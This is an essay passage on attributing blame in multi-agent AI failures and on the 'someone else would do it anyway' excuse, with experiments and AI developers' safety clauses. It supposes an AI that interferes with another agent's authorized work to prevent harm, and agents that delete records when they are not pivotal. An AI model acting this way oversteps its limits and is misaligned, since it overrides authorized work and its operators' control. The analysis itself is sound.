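When a failure depends on more than one step, Shah also estimates each step's Shapley value. In one test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent decides again. Rerunning from the first step, which repeats both, lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100 to 9 percent, and rerunning from the second lowers it to 30 percent. These effects of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to far more than the 91 points that rerunning both steps can remove. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 each, and Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about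 0 for a third step that didn't matter.

### When another agent compensates

Replay is misleading if another agent compensates for the change. Suppose A deletes the 100 records to free space, and the investigator reruns the job without A's command. Agent B notices that the disk is still full and deletes the records itself. The same 100 records are lost, so A's command appears to have had no effect. This is the preemption problem again, except that the original log contains no trace of a backup, because B had no reason to act until the investigator removed A's command.

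In HANSARD, Sardianos and colleagues handle this by holding some events at their recorded values. B deleted nothing in the original run, so the replay prevents B from deleting anything, and removing A now saves the records. Their rule reports A as a cause only if the effect over many replays is clearly above a threshold set for that finding. If holding events fixed, in sets up to a certain size, never reveals an effect, the result is only that the search found no cause, which doesn't show that the agent was innocent.

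Pinning is harder with language-model agents than with scheduled jobs. In the original run, B may have written "the disk has enough space," which was true after A's deletion. If the replay leaves out that deletion but pins the message, the other agents read a false report and may respond in ways unrelated to A. Pinning only B's commands avoids this, but B may then send messages about a deletion that the replay has blocked.

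Compensation can also make a repair look useless. If an investigator corrects a planner's mistake, a coder may then make a different one, and the job still fails. The correction removed a real cause, but a single rerun would not show that.

### Audita's gate, grade and check

Du and Chen designed Audita to handle redundancy, preemption and omissions, mainly in systems where AI agents direct robots. Agents sign every message they send each other, and include a list of the earlier messages they acted on and the change the message is meant to make. After an accident, Audita's analysis has four steps.

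1. The operator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming within half a meter of a person, and Audita follows the lists of earlier messages back from it.
2. The production gate drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
3. Audita grades the remaining messages, and any required message that an agent failed to send, using Halpern's modified definition and the degree of responsibility.
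4. Audita reruns the incident without each proposed cause, holding its witness fixed. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

A separate check compares each agent's conduct with duties that the operator registered beforehand. Audita can therefore report that an agent broke a rule but caused nothing, or that it contributed to the accident while following every rule.

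In the database example, A and B each get a degree of 1 under joint necessity. Under overdetermination, each gets 1/2, because both commands pass the gate but neither is a cause alone. Preemption is harder to handle. B's job deleted nothing, so the gate drops it and A's command initially gets 1. But if B's job runs when Audita reruns the incident without A's command, the records still disappear and A's command fails the check. A's command passes if the rerun holds B's job to its recorded result of deleting nothing, but that result then counts as a witness and lowers A's degree to 1/2.

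### Math problems and robot accidents

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving grade-school math problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers under a fixed rule, and a verifier. Du and Chen inserted faults and ran three sets of 480 cases. A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of the 145 failures, and no failure had a single culprit of the kind Who&When assumes.

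The researchers measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones, so lower scores are better. The language model that read the whole log scored 0.589. Rerunning the job without one message at a time scored 0.408, and the Shapley value scored 0.223. Audita scored 0.170 with access to the correct math answers and 0.159 without them. It did slightly better without them because the researchers' standard did not treat a solver as culpable if it followed its duties but made an honest mistake, and Audita could misjudge that error as a breach when it had the correct answer.

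Without the duty check, Audita's error was 0.408, the same as the simple replay method's. Its advantage on the math problems therefore came from knowing the agents' duties, not from its more elaborate definition of causation. The correct answers also depended on those duties. With the smallest model tested, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

CulpaBench, the researchers' second test, simulates a facility with several robots. They drew on 42 public records of robot accidents and built five main structures:

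- Redundancy: two planners each send a command that is enough to cause the accident.
- Inert twin: the log lists the same two commands, but a lock stops the second from having any effect.
- Preemption: a supervisor stops a dangerous command, and a later command causes the accident.
- Omission: a supervisor fails to send a required halt.
- Chain: one planner introduces an error and the others pass it along faithfully.

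The table gives the average error over 300 incidents of each kind.

| Method | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Language model, whole log at once | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Replay without one message | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |

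The first two columns show why the gate is useful. Their transcripts are identical, so a method that reads only the transcript must give both cases the same verdict, and the language model's verdict was correct only for the inert twin. Audita distinguishes them because it also has a record of which commands took effect, the same information that p and q provide in the database model.

Audita was scored against answers that come from the same definition of responsibility it uses, although the researchers calculated them with separate code. Its perfect scores therefore show that it applies the definition correctly, but not whether 1/2 is the right degree of responsibility for each of two redundant causes.

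The preemption column also covers an easier case than the database example, where B's job is still waiting when A acts. In CulpaBench, the supervisor has already stopped the first command, so removing the later one prevents the accident. The ordinary but-for test gives the right answer here, which is why simple replay also has no error in that column.

In the accident records, whenever several failures combined, each was necessary to the accident. Du and Chen took the case of redundant failures from law and philosophy instead. But the records cover industrial robots, and AI agents that share a model and instructions may be more likely to duplicate each other's mistakes.

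In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, the language models also named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named one. In another 74 cases, a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent the required halt. Audita blamed only the omission, while simple replay always blamed the one agent that had acted, even though that agent had broken no rule.

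### Complete records and exact replays

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. It must be possible to rerun the system exactly, all influence between agents must pass through the record, and each agent's signing key must remain under its owner's control. In a test where 31 percent of the coordination happened outside the record, Audita left part of the responsibility unassigned but didn't assign too much to any agent. Its results also depend on which duties the operator registers. Changing only those duties changed which agents Audita found culpable in 69.8 percent of the incidents, although the causal findings stayed the same.

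Exact replay is difficult with commercial models. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at its least random setting, because the computation depends slightly on which other requests the server is handling. Du and Chen got exact results by running open models on their own server, one replay at a time. For hosted models, Audita repeats the replay many times and reports a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the actions match the originals. If the match is low, the replay may be testing a different system.

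An investigator also has to restore the agents' surroundings. Liu and Li point out that a text log can't recreate hidden state, undo an irreversible operation or return an outside service to its earlier state. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. In the database example, an investigator would need a copy of the table from before 10:00.

The search also slows as the number of candidate causes grows. Audita's running time roughly doubled with each added candidate, from 0.92 seconds for 8 to 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

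## The argument that someone else would have done it anyway

After a loss, an investigator compares what happened with what would have happened without a given agent. The agent can make the same comparison in advance to justify acting, arguing that someone else would cause the loss anyway. In October 2016, Boris Johnson, then a British minister, faced a motion in parliament to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He replied that other Western countries would happily supply the arms with fewer scruples, as Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) recount in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*.

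1. If I refuse, someone else will do it.
2. So my refusal would not prevent any harm.
3. An act is permissible if refusing to do it would not prevent any harm.
4. So I may do it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish). In one of his examples, a scientist agrees that his country should not develop chemical and biological weapons, but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover pointed out that somebody will always accept work as a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber, so the argument would excuse almost anything. Still, he thought it very hard to refute, especially for people who judge decisions entirely by their consequences.

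### Replacement in ordinary decisions

The first two steps are often sensible. Suppose a hospital has one vacancy for a surgeon. You would save 50 lives in the job, and the next candidate would save 45. Taking the job saves 5 more lives at that hospital, plus any lives the other candidate saves by working elsewhere. If you counted all 50, you would make the same mistake as the unneeded rescuer in Parfit's First Rescue Mission.

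A similar question arises when a donor pays $1 million for a vaccination program that a foundation would otherwise have funded. The donor hasn't caused the vaccinations, but the foundation still has its $1 million. If it spends that money on a clinic that saves 60 lives, the donor's gift saved those lives. It would be equally wrong to credit the donor with the vaccinations or to value the gift at nothing.

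The person you replace is also free to do something else when the job is harmful. Glover noted that his scientist could refuse the weapons work and look for useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose jobs for their social value. Suppose the scientist's alternative project would be worth 30 and a rejected applicant's 10. The weapons research goes ahead either way, but if the scientist takes the job, the world is 20 worse off than if he refuses.

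### How much harm a refusal prevents

Let H be the harm I would do, p the probability that someone steps in if I refuse, and H′ the harm that person would do. Let e be any harm that my refusal prevents in other ways, for example by influencing other people. On average, refusing prevents

H − p × H′ + e.

If the replacement would do the same harm and e is 0, this equals (1 − p) × H. The table applies the formula to a harm of 100, such as the 100 lost records.

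| Situation | p | H′ | e | Harm prevented by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, identical replacement | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely, identical replacement | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain replacement, five minutes later | 1 | 95.1 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Certain but less capable replacement | 1 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Certain but more ruthless replacement | 1 | 130 | 0 | −30 |
| Certain replacement, and the refusal dissuades someone else | 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

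Step 2 follows from step 1 only if someone else is certain to step in, would do at least as much harm and would do it no later, and if refusing has no other benefit. Even a small chance that nobody steps in can matter if the harm is large. If a replacement is 99 percent likely and the loss would be a million records, refusing still saves 10,000 records on average.

When the replacement would do more harm, refusing makes things worse. Bernard Williams described such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, opposes chemical and biological warfare. He is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he declines, it will go to a man likely to pursue the research with more zeal. The formula favors accepting, but Williams doubted that this could be the right answer.

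Glover thought that e was the most promising reply to the weapons scientist. By refusing on principle, the scientist can make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work slowly, he has to keep up a deception for years and may find it hard to confine the dishonesty to one part of his life. But Glover conceded that e can be small. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might lose a great deal by refusing and influence nobody.

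Glover also described self-reinforcing effects, which he called *spirals*. When fewer people buy a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Refusals can spread in the same way, and so can the belief that everyone else will go ahead.

### When the replacements use the same argument

In the formula, p is a fixed number, but the people who might step in may be making the same calculation about me. Suppose several agents could each delete the 100 records. Each gains 10 points by deleting them, but loses 50 points if they would have survived without its command. An agent then deletes the records if it thinks the chance that no other agent will delete them is below 10/50, or 20 percent.

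With one other agent, A deletes the records only if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to do so. With seven others, each independently deleting them with probability q, A is pivotal only if all seven refrain, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. This is below 20 percent once q is just over 20 percent, so in a group of eight, a fairly mild suspicion of the others is enough to make everyone delete the records.

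Each of the eight can then truthfully claim that its own refusal would have saved no records. But the records would have survived if all eight had refused, so the group effect is 100. Parfit tried to explain what is wrong with such excuses by arguing that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

Falk and colleagues describe how reliance on this argument can spread through a group whose members care about the harm to different degrees. Some would cause the harm even if the outcome depended on them alone. Their presence lowers everyone else's chance of being pivotal, so people who care slightly more give in as well. This lowers the chance further, and the process can continue until only those who care most still refuse.

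### Markets and mice

Economists have tested whether people behave this way when real harm is at stake. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to have a mouse killed. When people decided alone, 46 percent accepted €10. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, the figure was 76 percent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

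Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, and others have cited the study as evidence that traders excuse themselves by saying somebody else would make the deal. But the bargaining between one buyer and one seller is a case of joint necessity. Either could save the mouse by refusing, and nobody was waiting to replace them, so the excuse wasn't available. In the larger market, which had two more sellers than buyers, a seller could have been replaceable, yet the percentage was about the same.

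The comparison is also weak because people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds and the study counted the lowest price that a seller accepted in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the number of rounds independently of whether people traded in a market. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the researchers donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the percentage willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

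| Setting | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding individually | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

The market made no significant difference in either column, but repetition did. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behaved well in one round may have felt entitled to behave worse in another. Breyer and Weimann had already argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013) that economists should interpret the mouse experiment in the opposite way.

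### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse more directly, by removing the bargaining and varying how much each person's choice mattered. In their study, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Each person in a group could take €10 or nothing, and if anyone took the money, the group's eight mice all died. The deaths were overdetermined when two or more people in a group took the money.

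The proportion who took the money rose from 46.0 percent among people deciding alone to 58.6 percent in the groups, and every mouse in the group condition died. The proportion rose even though a pivotal group member would kill eight mice instead of one.

The 12.6-point rise is better evidence that the excuse affected people's choices than the death of all the mice is. When any one person can cause the harm, the least scrupulous member of the group controls the outcome. If 54 percent of people refuse, the share who refused when alone, the chance that eight people all refuse independently is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 percent. With 16 groups, almost every mouse would have died even if nobody had behaved worse than that.

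Participants also estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. Those who thought this less likely were more likely to take the money. Since they gave the estimates after deciding, some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. Falk and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, where the money went either to the participant (€10) or to a charity for children with cancer (€15). Uninvolved observers made similar estimates, which suggests that self-serving beliefs didn't explain much.

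In the charity experiment, 39.7 percent kept the money when deciding alone, and 58.3 percent did so in groups of eight, none of which made its donation. When participants played again after seeing the result, the proportion rose by another 12.5 points in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone. In a version where the eight took turns and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 percent kept the money. Once one member had destroyed the donation by keeping the money, nearly everyone after them kept it too. Only 2 of the 30 groups donated.

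Participants mostly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. First movers in the turn-taking version put it at 31.3 percent on average, but of the 17 who refused the money, only two (11.8 percent) were in groups whose donation went through. According to the researchers' model, more accurate beliefs would have made people behave worse. Accurate predictions of other agents would likewise make an AI behave worse if it has a penalty only for losses that depend on it.

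Not everyone accepted the excuse, since 17.9 percent of participants who were certain they could not save the mice still refused the money. The share was almost the same in the charity experiment.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Laboratories had bred the mice for research that couldn't use them, and would have gassed them without the experiment. Compared with that outcome, participants who took the money killed no additional mouse, and those who refused it did a good deed by saving one. Participants learned this only afterward, so they compared the mouse's death with the life it would have had if they refused.

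### Traders whom anyone could replace

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman reintroduced replacement in a market experiment in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Each trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market each trader could trade only one unit, in another up to three, and in a third each could serve the whole market alone. Nobody was pivotal in the third market, because the others could make any trade that one person declined.

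When anyone could serve the whole market, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cancelled comparatively large donations, compared with 16 percent in the one-unit market and 32 percent in the three-unit market. A few unscrupulous traders could have produced a high volume of trade, but not such a high proportion of participants trying to trade. Ziegler and colleagues also gave some participants selected information from earlier sessions, which led them to believe that more of the others were trading, and those participants then traded more themselves.

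After trading, participants in all three markets still considered trading about equally inappropriate. So replacement made them more willing to trade without leading them to think it was acceptable.

Other evidence suggests that a strong norm can limit the excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper, reports that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did when no norm existed. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) describes the result more cautiously, as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. But a norm wasn't enough in the vaccine markets, even though participants mostly agreed that taking money in place of a donation was wrong.

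### Refusing when it changes nothing

If a replacement is certain and identical, and a refusal would influence nobody, then steps 1 and 2 are true and the argument depends on step 3.

One reply is to ask what would happen if everyone took the weapons job. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that the answer depends on how we describe the act. The full description is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everyone did only that, the research would be no worse than if nobody did, so the test gives the same result as asking about one person's act. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description might make the test dangerous to follow. For example, a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

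Another reply is that one's own part in the harm matters. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that a brave person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Williams defended something similar with the example of a traveler in a small South American town who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveler shoots one, the soldiers will free the others. Williams denied that the answer was obvious, though he didn't claim that the traveler should refuse. He thought that people who treat their revulsion at such an act as merely an unpleasant feeling lose part of their moral identity.

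Glover replied that people who refuse in order to keep their own hands clean may be making others suffer for it. He also thought we confuse judging people with judging acts. If the traveler said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire him and still think he chose wrongly. If he explained that he had read an interesting article by Williams and was preserving his integrity instead of saving nineteen lives, we would admire him less.

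Glover's reply is strong in the traveler's case because twenty people die if the traveler refuses and only one dies if he shoots. It has less force against someone who turns down the weapons job. If someone else would do the same work, the scientist's refusal harms nobody except perhaps his family, who lose his salary. The closer a replacement would come to producing the same outcome, the less a rule against taking part harms other people. This is also a reason to penalize an AI for losses it actually causes, since A can leave the deletion to B without making the outcome worse.

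Step 3 also depends on the claim that an act is permissible if it makes no difference, which many people reject even when they find it tempting. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before its 2001 bankruptcy and later served six years in prison, said that if he had objected, the company "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Participants in Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments held replaceable contributors less responsible, but still partly responsible.

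### When the rival is another AI developer

A company that builds a dangerous AI system can argue that a competitor would build it anyway. This reasoning has the same structure as an impact penalty that compares A's deletion with inaction. In both cases, the baseline already includes the harm that B's job or the competitor would have caused, so the action appears to add little or no harm.

Some companies have written a limited form of this reasoning into their safety policies. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it lowered them, Anthropic committed to acknowledging the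 overall risk and making the case for regulation to the US government.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a similar clause. It allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival developed or released a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

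OpenAI's conditions answer some of the objections to step 1. The company had to wait until a rival had acted, so it no longer had to guess p, and outsiders could object once it had announced the change. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Suppose four companies have safeguards at level 10 and a fifth releases a system at level 3. Each of the four could lower its safeguards to just above 3 and still be more careful than the fifth.

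A careful developer has a serious case for continuing to build. It can argue that H′ is larger than H because a rival would be less careful, just as the chemist who would replace George would be more zealous. Suppose that a rival is 95 percent likely to build the system if the careful developer stops, and would cause 120 units of harm on average instead of 100. By the formula, stopping prevents 100 − 0.95 × 120 = −14 units of harm, which means it increases expected harm by 14 units. By continuing, the careful developer can also study the most capable systems for dangers, show that safeguards are commercially practical, and advise governments from experience. If it stops alone, it loses these opportunities and the system's benefits, and its customers move to less cautious companies. If several competitors are close behind, stopping would cause only a short delay.

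These are serious considerations, and the definition of actual cause doesn't refute them. But the case depends on estimates that every developer has a reason to make in its own favor. Each can believe that it is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right. A developer that stays in the race may also make rivals hurry, and this harm should be counted in e but is easy to overlook.

An agent may also add to the harm others cause rather than take their place. A laboratory with one vacancy hires only one chemist, but two companies can both release dangerous systems in the same month. If a rival's release creates 100 units of risk and a second company's release adds 30, the second company can prevent 30 units by holding back, even though the rival is certain to go ahead.

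The second company might reply that its addition is too small to count. Glover discussed this kind of reasoning with an example in which a hundred bandits each steal a bowl of 100 beans from one of 100 villagers. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the bowls are empty. Glover proposed a *principle of divisibility*, by which each act causes a hundredth of the harm if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm. Likewise, several companies could each be right that relaxing their own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the risk, even though together they raise it a great deal.

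### What a developer can do that the AI can't

In the database example, B's job will run at 10:05 whatever A decides. But a developer's rivals respond to offers, promises and laws, so the developer can try to lower p as well as estimate it. It can offer to stop if the others stop, let outsiders check that it has kept its word, or ask a government to bind everyone.

A refusal can prevent much more harm if even one rival drops out. Suppose that if a developer refused to build a system, a rival at home would build it with a probability of 80 percent and a rival abroad with a probability of 60 percent, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them would build it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 92 percent, so refusing prevents, on average, 8 of 100 units of harm. If a law stops the rival at home, that chance falls to 60 percent and refusing prevents 40 units. An agreement that stopped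 the rivals in both countries would raise this to 100.

We might not want an AI to have the same powers. An AI that could lower p by blocking B's job would have a reason to interfere with authorized work, which is the clinginess that Turner worried about. Companies can also abuse the power to restrain their rivals, for example by supporting rules that only they can afford to follow. But legislators and courts can examine an agreement or a law before it takes effect, whereas an AI might act against another agent within seconds.

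The two cases also differ in who can remove the excuse. A's designers can change its penalty to cover every loss A causes, whatever B was about to do. No designer sets a company's objective, and causing a harm that a rival's product would have caused anyway doesn't in itself reduce the company's revenue. Governments can come closest to the designers' change by making companies liable for harm they cause even when another company would have caused it. Courts already do this when two people each set a fire big enough to burn down a house.

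We can test how much rivals matter to a company's decision by asking whether it would support an enforceable agreement that binds it and all of them. Suppose the company gains 10 from a release and would count the harm as a loss of 50 if it alone were responsible. It would hold back if its rivals did, so it should welcome the agreement. If it gains 60 instead, it would go ahead even if every rival had stopped, so the rivals aren't its reason. A company may have good grounds for opposing a particular agreement, such as weak inspections or a rival that refuses to sign. But if it opposes even an agreement that would reliably bind every rival, it can't justify the release by pointing to what those rivals would do.
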